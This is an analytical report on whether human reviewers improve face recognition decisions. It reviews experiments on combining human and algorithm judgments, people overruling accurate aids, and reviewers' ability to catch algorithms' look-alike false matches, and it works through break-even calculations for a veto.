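Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, worked out how unequal two judges can be before combining them stops helping. Their volunteers worked in pairs and had to say which of two brief displays contained a faint target. Write s for a judge's sensitivity, meaning how sharply the judge's answers respond to a real difference. If two people share only how confident they are, their joint sensitivity is at best

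(s₁ + s₂) / √2

The pair's predicted sensitivity is lower than the better judge's whenever the weaker judge is less than about 41% as sensitive as the better one. The experimenters tested this by secretly adding noise to one person's display. Most pairs below the limit did worse than their better member.

If the two judges could instead share what they saw and how reliable it was, their combined sensitivity would be √(s₁² + s₂²), which is never lower than the better judge's own. A weak judge with independent errors therefore does harm only when given too much weight, as can happen when all opinions are averaged equally.

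Doctors show a similar pattern. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2016), in *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, found that similar accuracy among doctors was a key condition for pooling to improve diagnoses of breast and skin cancer. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* reports that pooling the judgments of readers who differ greatly in accuracy gives worse results than the best reader alone, but recommends pooling when each reader's accuracy is unknown. An agency with a well-tested face algorithm, by contrast, usually knows whether the algorithm or the human reviewer is more accurate.

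Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, applied this idea to faces. Their proximal accuracy rule is to combine two judges only if their accuracy is similar. They reanalysed two older tests. In the first, 73 people had 30 seconds to rate each of 84 pairs of faces on a five-point scale from 1 ("sure they are the same person") to 5 ("sure they are different people"). Half the pairs showed the same person. The participants were 27 forensic examiners, 32 students and 14 people who had attended a professional meeting on facial identification but had no training in it.

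A neural network measured how far apart the two faces in each pair were. To put this distance on the human scale, the team stretched it so that its lowest and highest values coincided with the lowest and highest human ratings:

scaled distance = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min) × (h_max − h_min) + h_min

Here s is the network's distance and h stands for the human ratings. A distance one quarter of the way up the network's range becomes a 2 on the five-point scale. If a person rated the same pair 4, the average is 3. The team calculated an AUC from these averages for each person paired with the network.

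The benefit of averaging a person's answers with the network's shrank steadily as the gap in accuracy between them grew (a correlation of −0.90). The network alone had an AUC of 0.947, and averaging helped only when the person's AUC was at least 0.855, which is 0.092 lower. When the team averaged everyone with the network, 24.66% of the pairings did worse than the network alone, and the worst had an AUC of 0.874. The team then tried selective fusion, which averages the network with people who meet the 0.855 threshold and uses the network's answers alone for the rest.

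The second test used the 184 people, the 20 pairs and the best network from the 2018 study of examiners and algorithms.

| Mean AUC, except where stated | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Network averaged with everyone | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Selective fusion | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| Best arrangement of people in pairs, no network | 0.973 | 0.961 |
| Largest gap at which averaging helped | 0.092 | 0.188 |

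In the second test, always including a person gave a worse average result than using the network alone. The median pairing still scored 0.969, so a minority of weak judges caused most of the decline. Pairs of people did well without any network, but only after the team searched all possible pairings for the best arrangement. Random pairs averaged 0.946 in the first test and 0.874 in the second.

### How far the limit can be trusted

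The two tests are good evidence that very unequal judges should not get equal weight, but much weaker evidence for the size of the gain from selective fusion. Phillips and colleagues chose each cut-off to give the highest average on the same data that they used to report the gain. With a very small cut-off, the network decides everything, so the best average could not have been lower than the network's own score. They also used the same ratings to measure each person's accuracy and the benefit of including that person, so someone who got lucky would have counted as both accurate and helpful.

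A stricter check would measure people on one set of photographs, fix the cut-off and apply it to another set. The second test instead used its own cut-off of 0.188, twice as large as the first. That cut-off would have admitted people with an AUC of 0.76 in the first test.

The second test is also very small. It had 12 same-person pairs and eight different-person pairs, so each AUC is based on 96 comparisons of a same-person pair with a different-person pair. The network ranked 92 of these correctly. The median AUC under selective fusion was 0.969, which corresponds to 93 correct rankings.

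A rough calculation suggests that shared errors could explain why the two limits differ. If people's ratings and the network's scores follow bell curves of equal width and their errors are independent, the 41% limit from Bahrami and colleagues translates into an AUC of about 0.75 for the first test and 0.76 for the second. The observed limit in the second test, 0.770, is close to this. The limit in the first test, 0.855, is much stricter, as expected if the people and the network shared many errors there. A correlation of about 0.37 between their errors would account for it. Other explanations are possible, but the limit may depend on how strongly the errors are correlated, so an agency can't simply adopt either figure as its own.

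The networks also date from 2015 and 2017. A current algorithm might have an AUC of 0.9999 on an agency's clearer photographs. By the same rough calculation, a reviewer would need an AUC of at least 0.94 to improve on it if their errors were independent of the algorithm's, and about 0.99 if the errors overlapped as much as in the first test. Many people could reach such scores on easy photographs, but even a perfect result would raise the AUC by only 0.0001. The potential gain is larger on poor images, where algorithms still make many errors. Neither test covers the worst of these images.

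Equal averaging works especially poorly with strict thresholds. Suppose a reviewer feels sure, once in a few hundred pairs, that two strangers are the same person. Those ratings could raise some strangers' averages above those of many true matches. To keep false matches at one in a million, the agency would then have to raise the threshold and miss more true matches. Such rare errors barely affect the AUC, so a reviewer could pass the proximal accuracy rule and still make the system worse at the threshold the agency uses. Giving the reviewer less weight would reduce the problem.

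### What an agency would have to measure

To apply the rule, an agency needs an AUC for each reviewer and for its algorithm on the same pairs of faces. It must know whether each pair shows the same person, and the pairs should resemble the ones reviewers will see at work. Reviewers have to rate the pairs without knowing the similarity score, because people who see the algorithm's answer first may judge differently. A team average is not enough, because the rule depends on how close each reviewer's AUC is to the algorithm's.

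Short tests can't reliably sort reviewers by accuracy. By a standard formula for the uncertainty of an AUC, a reviewer who scores 0.855 on 42 same-person pairs and 42 different-person pairs could easily have a true AUC from 0.77 to 0.94. Narrowing that range to 0.02 either way would take about 1,500 pairs in total, or more than 12 hours at 30 seconds per pair. Agencies might instead collect ratings over months of ordinary work, if they later learn the correct answers from fingerprints or other evidence.

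The agency also needs to know how often the reviewer is wrong on the pairs that the algorithm gets wrong. It cannot work this out from their separate accuracy scores. Amin and colleagues describe a 2025 result by Peng and others that, without data on how two judges' judgments are related, no combination of their calibrated predictions improves on both, except under restrictive conditions.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show how demanding the requirement becomes when one judge's accuracy is uncertain. In their model, a person who knows their own accuracy decides whether to use an AI's forecasts. The algebra works equally well for an agency that knows its algorithm's accuracy but is unsure of its reviewer's. With bell-shaped errors, the agency can be certain of a gain from giving the reviewer some weight only if

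γ < δ × N

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the reviewer's errors and the algorithm's, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the reviewer's ratings and the truth, and N is the share of the variation in the algorithm's scores that is noise. For a nearly perfect algorithm, N is close to zero, so even a slight positive covariance between the errors removes the guarantee. If the errors are independent or negatively correlated, any reviewer whose ratings reliably carry some information about the truth can help, provided those ratings are given a small enough weight.

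Measuring the overlap is hardest for the agencies with the best software, because they have the fewest errors to study. An algorithm that is right 99% of the time makes 100 errors in 10,000 pairs. The best algorithm on visa and border photographs misses about 14 true matches in 10,000, so an agency using it would need more than 70,000 same-person pairs to collect 100 misses. The agency would have to repeat the measurement after a software update, because the new version will have a different accuracy and make different errors. A reviewer who improved the old version's results may worsen the new one's.

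## What happens when people can overrule the algorithm?

The gains from averaging came from people who judged the photographs separately, but reviewers usually see the algorithm's answer first. Experiments on this arrangement have had very similar results. A good algorithm makes people more accurate, but on average they still make more errors than the algorithm would alone.

### The standard experiment

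Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, ran five experiments with 608 people recruited online. Each person judged 84 pairs of photographs unaided, answering "same" or "different", and then another 84 pairs of equal difficulty. For the second set, a line below the question showed a face recognition system's answer, but the person still had to decide. The instructions told people to correct the system whenever they thought it was wrong, and in four of the experiments the instructions also stated exactly how accurate the system would be. A control group judged both sets without help. Its accuracy never changed by much more than one percentage point in any experiment, so practice does not explain the results.

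The neural network behind this aid classified all 168 pairs correctly, which would have left people nothing to correct. Carragher and Hancock therefore reversed its answer on a few pairs with similarity scores near the threshold, because it had come closest to getting those wrong. An aid that was 97.6% accurate gave two wrong answers in 84.

Two later studies varied the procedure. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, tested 160 people on an easier set of photographs and measured how much they trusted the aid. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, had 129 people judge every pair before and after seeing the aid's answer. The last column of the table shows how much of the accuracy gap between unaided people and the aid people closed when they had its help.

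| Experiment | Aid alone | People alone | People with the aid | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Hancock, answer only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% | 36% |
| The same, with a similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% | 49% |
| Less accurate aid, accuracy disclosed | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% | 46% |
| Less accurate aid, accuracy not disclosed | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% | 37% |
| Aid wrong on pairs that people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% | 50% |
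| Aid wrong on pairs that people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% | 47% |
| Carragher and colleagues | 95.0% | 82.2% | 91.3% | 71% |
| Hua and colleagues | 92.3% | 65.3% | 78.9% | 50% |

Carragher and Hancock had expected one exception, in their last experiment, where one version of the aid was wrong on eight pairs that about 96% of people judge correctly without help. People could have beaten the aid by correcting those errors and following it on every other pair, but they scored more than seven points below it. They became less accurate even on the easy pairs when the aid's wrong answer appeared underneath. This is a problem for the usual argument for human review, which is that a person will at least notice obvious mistakes.

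### Correct answers overturned and errors accepted

A person using the aid can make a mistake by overturning a correct answer or by accepting a wrong one. The aid gives so few wrong answers that most mistakes must be of the first kind. In the first row of the table, people using the aid made 16.5 errors per 100 decisions, and the aid itself made 2.4. Even if people accepted all 2.4 wrong answers, they must have overturned at least 14.1 correct ones.

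| Per 100 decisions | Aid's own errors | People's final errors | Errors accepted | Correct answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Hancock, answer only | 2.4 | 16.5 | at most 2.4 | at least 14.1 |
| The same, with a similarity score | 2.4 | 13.4 | at most 2.4 | at least 11.0 |
| Aid wrong on easy pairs | 9.5 | 17.1 | at most 9.5 | at least 7.6 |
| Carragher and colleagues | 5.0 | 8.7 | 2.2 | 6.5 |
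| Hua and colleagues | 7.7 | 21.1 | 5 to 6 | 15 to 16 |

In the test by Carragher and colleagues, the aid gave 38 correct answers and two wrong ones. On average, people caught 1.1 of the two errors, a respectable rate, but overturned 2.6 of the correct answers, which raised the number of errors from two to about 3.5.

Hua and colleagues report that people changed 138 of their 774 decisions about pairs the aid got wrong from right to wrong, and that accuracy on those pairs fell by between 31% and 45% of its unaided level, depending on how long people saw the photographs. We can estimate from these figures that people were right on roughly 45% of those pairs before they saw the aid's answer and on 27% afterwards.

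People in this experiment answered twice, and they changed about 1,660 of their answers. All but about ten of those changes were towards the aid's answer. So when people "overturned" a correct answer from the aid, they had nearly always kept their own wrong answer rather than abandoned a right one.

They were also poor at judging when to defer to the aid. They switched to its answer about half the time when it was right and their first answer was wrong, and about 40% of the time when it was wrong and their first answer was right. Someone who could recognise the aid's errors would nearly always switch in the first case and hardly ever in the second. By the same estimate, the aid was right in about nine of every ten disagreements, so always deferring to it would have cut the average person's errors from about 16 to about 6 in 78 decisions.

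Switching depended on how sure people felt. They moved to the aid's answer on about 30% of the pairs where their first answer was a guess, 16% of those they had marked "probably" and 7% of those they had marked "definitely". These rates were almost the same whether the aid was right or wrong. Confidence was not a good guide to when to switch, because even first answers marked "definitely" were right only 74% of the time, while the aid was right 92% of the time. Hua and colleagues had told everyone how accurate the aid was.

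### How far the answer pulls people towards it

People rely on an algorithm but also overrule it too often. Earlier experiments mostly stressed the reliance. Howard and colleagues gave volunteers 12 pairs of faces with labels that were right only half the time, and the volunteers' ratings still moved towards the label. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) reports that Barragan and colleagues found in 2022 that this effect was stronger when the people in the photographs wore face masks. Fysh and Bindemann found in 2018 that labels influenced even people who had been told to ignore them.

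These results fit with the later ones if people give the algorithm some weight, but too little when it is very accurate. Its answer would then change their decisions when they are unsure, but not when they feel certain. The results with masks fit this explanation, and so do those under time pressure. Participants in Hua's experiment changed 17.7% of their answers when they had two seconds to look at each pair, and 14.8% when they had ten. The aid made up most of the accuracy they had lost by looking so briefly, and final accuracy was 77.6% after two seconds and 79.8% after ten.

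The system's answer also sways people on false matches, the errors that matter most to a reviewer with a veto. In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, people's accuracy fell by about 15 points when the system wrongly labelled two strangers "same", and by about five when it wrongly labelled two pictures of one person "different". The system made only two errors of each kind, so the difference may be due to the particular photographs. But the drop for strangers means that some people who would have spotted a false match unaided accepted it after seeing the system's label.

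People follow an algorithm less readily when it is often wrong, though. Carragher and Hancock also built an aid that was right on only 54.8% of pairs, barely better than chance. If people had followed it as readily as they followed the accurate one, their accuracy would have fallen by roughly eight points. It fell by one point or less, even when the instructions said only that the aid would be correct on "most" trials. Presumably people noticed it getting easy pairs wrong and stopped following it.

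People working with the bad aid scored about 74%, far above the aid's own 54.8%, which is the best result for human review in these experiments. A reviewer who makes a good system slightly worse might still limit the damage if that system failed badly, for instance after a faulty update or when a new camera took pictures it couldn't handle. An agency could get the same protection more cheaply by regularly testing the system on pairs with known answers, but only if it kept up the testing.

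### Trust, and the people who beat the aid

If people give a good aid too little weight, those who trust it more should do better, and in the 2024 study they did. Before the aided half, Carragher and colleagues asked everyone whether they trusted the system to help them. The 130 people who said yes improved by a median of 10 points, and the 30 who said no by 6.25. A finer measure, trust in the system minus confidence in oneself, correlated at 0.32 with the share of possible improvement each person achieved. The 25 people who believed they were better at the task than the system had done no better than the others unaided, and they gained much less from the help.

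People who trusted the aid were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. On the two pairs it got wrong, they gave an average of 1.06 correct answers, compared with an expected 1.55 without the aid. Distrustful people gave 1.33, compared with an expected 1.57. Trust still improved accuracy overall, because it also made people less likely to reject the aid's correct answers, and there were 19 of those for every error. But someone who trusted the aid completely would score exactly 95%, the same as the aid alone, so there would be no point in employing them.

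Only trust in the specific system seems to be related to how well people use it. Mueller and colleagues measured 56 people's general attitudes to AI with ten questions and found no relation to how well they used a face recognition aid.

Some people did improve on the aid, which was 95% accurate. Of the 160, 15 reached 100% and another 22 reached 97.5%. Carragher and colleagues suggest that such people, who tended to be good at matching faces and inclined to trust automation, might suit jobs that combine face matching with automation. But luck may explain some of these scores, because the aid made only two errors and a person could beat it by getting one or two photographs right that others get wrong. If all 160 people had been equally able, chance would have produced about three perfect scores and about 18 scores above 95%. The actual numbers, 15 and 37, are high enough to suggest real differences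 in ability, but perhaps half of the people who beat the aid would not do so again. The three participants who had perfect scores without the aid scored 92.5%, 95% and 97.5% with it.

When people are more accurate than the algorithm advising them, its advice is not always the reason. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 94 students each judged four blocks of 48 pairs, three with the algorithm's advice and one without. Thirty students beat the algorithm's accuracy in the block without advice, compared with 30, 31 and 40 in the blocks with it.

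After reading that the aid would be right 95% of the time, participants in the 2024 study predicted on average that they would be right 81.5% of the time with its help. Only 12 expected to do better than the aid. It is unclear why so many people planned to overrule a system they knew was better. They may have thought the task was about their own judgment, since the experimenters had asked for it. An officer whose job title includes the word "review" may well feel the same.

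### Changing when and how the answer appears

If reviewers make mistakes because they see the algorithm's answer at the wrong time or in an unhelpful form, an agency could fix that by changing the software. Researchers have tried several such changes.

Hua and colleagues made people commit to an answer before seeing the algorithm's, which should stop them from simply copying it. People closed half of the gap, about the same as in experiments where the algorithm's answer was visible from the start. The comparison is rough because the tests used different photographs, but it suggests that answering first doesn't solve the problem, and doing so may encourage people to stick with a first answer that was wrong.

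*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested 80 people, comparing advice shown automatically with advice that appeared only when a person pressed a key. The algorithm was right on 92.5% of face pairs. People asked for advice on about a quarter of the pairs, and overall accuracy was the same either way. When they had to ask for advice, people did slightly worse on the pairs the algorithm got right, because they often didn't look at its answer. They did slightly better on the pairs it got wrong, but that difference could be due to chance. When people did ask, they followed the advice more often than when it appeared automatically, including when it was wrong.

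The 94 students mentioned above used the same algorithm throughout, but it was labelled as 95% accurate in one block, 70% accurate in another and of unknown accuracy in a third. The students' own accuracy did not differ significantly among the three blocks. Carragher and Hancock likewise found no significant difference between people who knew how accurate the aid was and people who didn't.

When an algorithm reports only "same" or "different", reviewers can't tell whether the similarity score was close to the threshold. Showing them the score should help them overrule the algorithm in the right places, much like referring only borderline pairs to a person. In Carragher and Hancock's test, the threshold was 0.50, the aid's two errors had scores of 0.45 and 0.55, and every correct answer had a score further from the threshold. Anyone who overruled the aid on only the two closest pairs would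 therefore have scored 100%. Participants averaged 86.6%, not significantly better than when they saw only the aid's answer.

Kokje and colleagues found that 75 people scored slightly higher, by 1.13 points, when they saw a similarity percentage as well as the algorithm's answer. The whole gain came from pairs the algorithm got right. On pairs it got wrong, people did no better with the percentage, and if anything did a little worse. The percentage seems to have made the algorithm more persuasive, which helps when the algorithm is good but doesn't help people catch its errors.

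The most encouraging result comes from Mueller and colleagues, who showed one group of Londoners a similarity score and another group only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups rated their certainty on a six-point scale, and they distinguished same-person pairs from different-person pairs equally well. But people who saw scores changed their ratings less when the score was near the threshold, as they should, while people who saw only the answer changed theirs by the same amount on every pair. The group with scores was also less inclined to call everything a match, a tendency that matters because nine in ten pairs here were matches.

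Mueller and colleagues conclude that seeing the algorithm's answer without its score biases people towards "match". That is doubtful, because the 111 people in their third group, who had no algorithm at all, leaned towards "match" about as much. The large share of matches is probably enough to produce the lean, and the scores reduced it. Their advice to show the score is still sound, because doing so has no downside and makes reviewers more careful on the closest calls.

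None of these changes made the average person more accurate than the algorithm. The largest reliable gain in accuracy was about one point, while people in the experiments by Carragher, Hancock and Hua averaged about four to 14 points below the algorithm.

### Are the experiments unfair to reviewers?

Members of the public took these tests on their own computers for a few pounds or course credit. Unlike border officers, they had nothing to lose by being wrong. Kokje and colleagues did promise a bonus to the top tenth of performers in their study of timing, but that incentive is not comparable to what a border officer has at stake.

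Lack of experience probably matters less than it seems, since passport officers do no better than untrained people. Carragher and Hancock also cite a 2015 experiment in which officers who used face recognition at work chose wrongly from its lists of candidates more than half the time, as students did. Forensic examiners are far more accurate, so they would presumably overturn fewer correct answers, but no experiment described here let them overrule an algorithm. The objection therefore supports human review by specialists who have time for it, but not so much by ordinary officers at a desk or beside a van.

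The experiments can also fairly be criticized as unrealistic, because the experimenters planted most of the aid's errors, at rates of 2% to 10%, far above those of leading algorithms on good photographs. But realistic error rates would make human review look worse, because reviewers can add accuracy only by correcting the algorithm's errors. In the 2024 study, people caught a little over half of the aid's errors. To match a 95% accurate aid working alone, they could have overturned at most one correct answer in 34, but they overturned about one in 15. If the aid erred once in 1,000 pairs and people caught the same share of its errors, the limit would be one correct answer in 1,800.

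The experiment by Mueller and colleagues comes close to that situation. Their algorithm made no errors on the 160 pairs, and the researchers did not add any deliberately. They told participants that it had been over 99.9% accurate on similar tests. All 110 people who saw its answers could have scored 100% by always agreeing with it, but none did. Every error that remained after they saw its answers came from rejecting a correct one.

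Planted errors might differ from an algorithm's own mistakes, which could look so odd to a person that they are easy to catch. The experiment with easy errors was meant to imitate this, but reviewers still did not improve on the algorithm's accuracy. In Kokje and colleagues' first display experiment, the errors were the algorithm's own, and average aided accuracy again did not exceed the algorithm's. That algorithm, an openly available network that got 92.9% of the pairs right, is far weaker than a leading commercial system and made only 14 errors on these photographs, so this is only weak evidence.

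A better objection is that many pairs in ordinary work are easier than those in face matching tests, so reviewers would overturn fewer correct answers. The results support this. On Carragher and Hancock's photographs, which people judged correctly about 76% of the time unaided, they overturned at least one correct answer in seven when the aid was 97.6% accurate and gave only its answer. On the easier photographs used in 2024, they overturned one in 15. The rates in these experiments therefore shouldn't be applied directly to a passport desk. But the algorithm also makes fewer errors on easier photographs, which leaves reviewers fewer to catch. If it errs once in 1,000, a reviewer who overturns one correct answer in 100 would still add more errors than they could correct.

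Most of the experiments also used equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs, whereas mismatches are rare at a border. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed about a quarter of the mismatches when 50% of the pairs were mismatched, and nearly half when 10% were. Other researchers have found no such loss of accuracy, perhaps because they didn't tell participants after each pair whether their answer was right. Several agree, however, that people lean towards answering "match" when matches are common.

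Kokje and colleagues tested 78 people who had an algorithm's help in comparing pairs of faces, and varied the proportion of mismatched pairs. People were no less accurate overall when 10% or 5% of pairs were mismatched than when half were, and more of them beat the algorithm: 13 people at 50%, 26 at 10% and 29 at 5%. This increase is weak support for human review, because anyone could have beaten the algorithm in the 5% condition by answering "match" every time without looking. That would have been right for 38 of the 40 pairs, while the algorithm was right for 37. The condition also included only two mismatched pairs, one of them with wrong advice, so it provides almost no evidence about how well people catch impostors.

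Rare mismatches thus change which errors reviewers make. When almost every pair is a match, reviewers will tend to approve. They will make fewer errors in total and turn away fewer genuine travellers than the standard experiment suggests, but they will also catch fewer impostors, which is the purpose of the check. By contrast, when most alerts from a police camera van are false, an officer who gets used to rejecting them may dismiss the rare correct one. None of these experiments tested people on a series of pairs that were mostly mismatches.

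## Can reviewers catch the algorithm's own false matches?

In the tests of whether people overrule the algorithm, experimenters planted most of the errors. Reviewers at work see a commercial algorithm's real false matches, which tend to pair people who look alike. Untrained people still reject about four in five of these. But they also reject many true matches, so letting people veto matches reduces total errors only when a large share of the matches the algorithm declares are false.

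### Why a better algorithm leaves harder errors

The reviewer sees a pair of different people only if its similarity score reaches the threshold. Most strangers look nothing alike, and their pairs score far below it. A better algorithm removes more of these easy pairs, so look-alikes make up a larger share of the remaining false matches. This selection effect makes the reviewer's job harder, even though the reviewer is as able and careful as before.

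Suppose a system compares a million pairs of different people, 1,000 of which are look-alikes, and that a reviewer mistakes the look-alikes for the same person 50% of the time and the other pairs 2% of the time. These numbers are invented.

| | Older algorithm | Better algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary strangers declared a match | 10,000 | 10 |
| Look-alikes declared a match | 300 | 100 |
| False matches the reviewer accepts | 350 | 50 |
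| Share of false matches the reviewer accepts | 3% | 46% |

With the better algorithm, the reviewer lets through nearly half of the false matches instead of 3%, but only 50 get past both checks instead of 350. The whole system can therefore improve even as the reviewer's catch rate falls. The same reviewer contributes less, however, removing 60 false matches instead of 9,950.

A stricter threshold has the same effect, since it also removes the least similar pairs first. A larger database does too, because a search of a million faces will usually find a closer look-alike than a search of a thousand.

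The effect depends on people and algorithms judging the same pairs of strangers to be similar. If they relied on unrelated features, a high similarity score would not make a false match more convincing to a person. The European proficiency test suggested that people and algorithms do agree, but it included only seven pairs of different people. Research at the University of Notre Dame compared commercial and open-source algorithms with 4,000 people. According to the Lucy Family Institute's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*, people and algorithms generally agreed on how similar faces were, although accuracy varied with the race of the viewer and of the face.

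### Look-alikes from large databases

The first test on real search results came from Australia's passport office, which searches its database for applicants who already hold a passport under another name. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, ran applicants' photographs through commercial software that picked the eight most similar faces from more than a million passport photographs. In half the lists, the experimenters replaced the lowest-scoring candidate with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to find the applicant or say that none of the eight matched.

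Students gave the right answer for 45% of adults and 39% of children. In a second experiment, with 18 seconds per list, passport officers who checked such lists every day were right 48% of the time, the same as untrained people. Officers with many years of service did no better than recent recruits. Seven specialist examiners were right 69% of the time. They missed the applicant as often as everyone else but picked the wrong person less often, and reviewers need that second skill to veto the algorithm's false matches.

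In earlier tests, people made errors on about 30% of line-ups of ten faces. Those photographs were taken only minutes apart, while the adult passport photographs were taken nearly ten years apart on average. Ageing can explain why people failed to find an applicant who was on the list, but not why they so often picked somebody when the applicant was absent. White and colleagues concluded that software searching millions of photographs finds strangers who look more like the applicant than those experimenters can find in a small collection.

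A side result fits this explanation. The participants, who were tested in Australia, were right slightly more often on non-white applicants (52%) than on white ones (48%), even though people usually do worst on faces of another race. White and colleagues, who had not planned this comparison, suggested a possible reason. About three-quarters of passport holders were white, so the software had a much larger pool in which to find look-alikes for white applicants.

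Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, found that both novices and experienced reviewers picked more wrong faces and found fewer right ones with lists of 100 candidates than with shorter lists. Reviewers who succeeded usually did so quickly, while those whose first search failed tended to guess.

These experiments used older software. In *Are contemporary facial recognition algorithms making human facial comparison performance worse* (*Forensic Science International*, 2024), Clothier, Michalski and colleagues asked whether better algorithms make review harder. Edakoth and colleagues cite the paper as showing that they can. But candidate lists cannot show what happens at a particular threshold, because a search with no threshold returns strangers however low their scores.

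### False matches from four commercial algorithms

Edakoth and colleagues filled this gap in 2026 by comparing passport-style photographs of about 2,090 people using four commercial algorithms, labelled A to D. Each algorithm missed at most 1% of true matches, even when set to allow one false match in a million. The team sorted the highest-scoring pairs of different people into three bands by the strictest threshold each pair passed. A pair in the strictest band would count as a match at a false match rate of one in 100,000 but not at one in a million.

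After removing twins, the team took each algorithm's three highest-scoring pairs from each band. They added three true matches per algorithm to stop people from answering "different" every time. The 801 volunteers had no training in comparing faces. Each judged 12 pairs from one algorithm, with no time limit and without seeing the algorithm's answer. They answered on a seven-point certainty scale, and the team counted "not sure" as "different people".

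The table shows the share of false matches that the volunteers accepted as the same person. The middle band's overall figure and the figures for individual algorithms are calculated from the sensitivity and response bias that the team reported.

| False match rate | All | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 6% | 7% | 11% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 10% | 11% | 11% | 10% |
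| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 16% | 24% | 29% | 17% |

In Edakoth and colleagues' results, the share of false matches that people caught fell from 91.5% to 79% at the strictest setting, while the share they accepted more than doubled. They overstate the drop in their discussion, where they write that detection of false matches fell by more than half.

Even 79% is a good result for untrained people reviewing the errors of software that is normally much more accurate than they are. It also shows that the strongest critics of human review are wrong on one point, because people can evidently see differences that a high similarity score does not reflect. They may have used scars or other marks, which some algorithms ignore.

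The rise from 8.5% to 21% is good evidence for the selection effect, though the size of the rise is less certain. Nearly all of it occurred in the strictest band, which contained only nine distinct pairs of faces because some pairs appeared in more than one version of the test. Even with a large sample of reviewers, a few especially close look-alikes could account for a good part of the rise.

The evidence for differences between algorithms is weaker still, because each figure in the last four columns comes from only three pairs. The statistical tests show that other volunteers would probably find algorithm C's three pairs in the strictest band harder than algorithm D's, but can't show that C's next three false matches would also be harder.

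Edakoth and colleagues suggest that agencies choosing which algorithm to buy should consider how well people catch its errors. If the difference between C and D held up, reviewers would let through about 1.75 times as many of C's false matches as of D's. On good photographs, an agency could offset most of that difference by making C's threshold about twice as strict, which would add very few missed matches. An algorithm's accuracy would still matter more than how well reviewers catch its errors.

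The test was easier than real work. All the photographs were sharp, frontal and evenly lit. The volunteers also judged each pair without a label, whereas an officer normally knows that the system has declared a match, which makes people more likely to accept it.

The test also stopped at a false match rate of one in a million, because the team's collection of faces was too small to produce enough false matches at lower rates. The British police software that Mansfield tested works at roughly one in 60 million. If the selection effect continues at stricter thresholds, reviewers would catch fewer than 79% of that software's false matches, but no test has measured how many fewer.

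### How common false alerts must be

The volunteers accepted only 67% of the true matches, so a veto based on their answers would have discarded a third of the system's correct results. Whether such a veto is worthwhile depends on how many of the declared matches are false.

Write p for the share of declared matches that are false, R_f for the share of false matches the reviewer rejects, and R_t for the share of true matches the reviewer rejects by mistake. For each declared match, the veto removes p × R_f false matches and adds (1 − p) × R_t missed ones. It therefore lowers the total number of errors only if

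p > R_t / (R_t + R_f)

With the results from the strictest band, the break-even point is 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.79), or about 29%. If fewer than 29% of alerts are false, the veto adds more errors than it removes.

The police van from the first section can fall on either side of this line, depending on how many wanted people are in the crowd. With 200 wanted people among 60,000 passers-by, the system sent 178 correct alerts and 10 false ones, so about 5% were false. Letting reviewers veto alerts would remove about eight false alerts and lose 59 correct ones. With only two wanted people, about 85% of alerts were false, and the veto would still remove about eight false alerts but lose, on average, less than one correct one.

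Catching more false matches barely lowers the break-even point. A reviewer who caught every false match but still rejected a third of the true ones would lower it only from 29% to 25%. A reviewer who still caught 79% of false matches but wrongly rejected only 5% of true ones would lower it to 6%. An agency that wants reviewers to reduce total errors should therefore focus mainly on how many true matches they wrongly reject.

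So far the calculation treats a false match and a missed match as equally bad. If a false match is k times as costly, the condition becomes

p > R_t / (R_t + k × R_f)

If a wrongful stop is 100 times as bad as missing a wanted person (k = 100), the break-even point falls to about 0.4%, and the officer's veto is worthwhile in both crowds, even where it discards 59 correct alerts to prevent eight wrongful stops. If a missed match is ten times as bad as a false one, as it might be when police are looking for a kidnapped child, the break-even point rises to about 81%.

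At a passport gate, nearly every declared match is true. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. If the same share of travellers at a gate were impostors, and the gate let through one impostor in 1,000, the most that the Frontex guidelines allow, about one accepted traveller in 400,000 would be an impostor. If reviewers were as error-prone as the volunteers, rechecking every accepted traveller would do more good than harm only if admitting an impostor were about 170,000 times as harmful as wrongly turning back a genuine traveller.

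Impostors who choose the passport of somebody they resemble would get past the gate far more often, so that figure is too high for them. If one in ten got through, the required ratio would fall to about 1,700, but the reviewer would also find them harder to spot.

By contrast, every search for duplicate passport applications returns eight candidates. If one applicant in 400 is a fraud, nearly all of those candidates are people other than the applicant. The office can't treat them all as matches, so a person or software has to reject the false matches.

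### Do people really reject a third of true matches?

The 67% figure overstates how often reviewers with a veto would reject true matches. Edakoth and colleagues used only six distinct true pairs, the hardest by the algorithms' scores among those that passed the strictest threshold. Each volunteer also saw nine pairs of different people and three of the same person, which may have encouraged the answer "different". Reviewers who mostly see true matches would probably reject fewer of them.

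The false matches tested were also the highest-scoring in each band, so reviewers would probably catch somewhat more of the others than the table suggests. Both corrections raise the estimate of how well the veto works.

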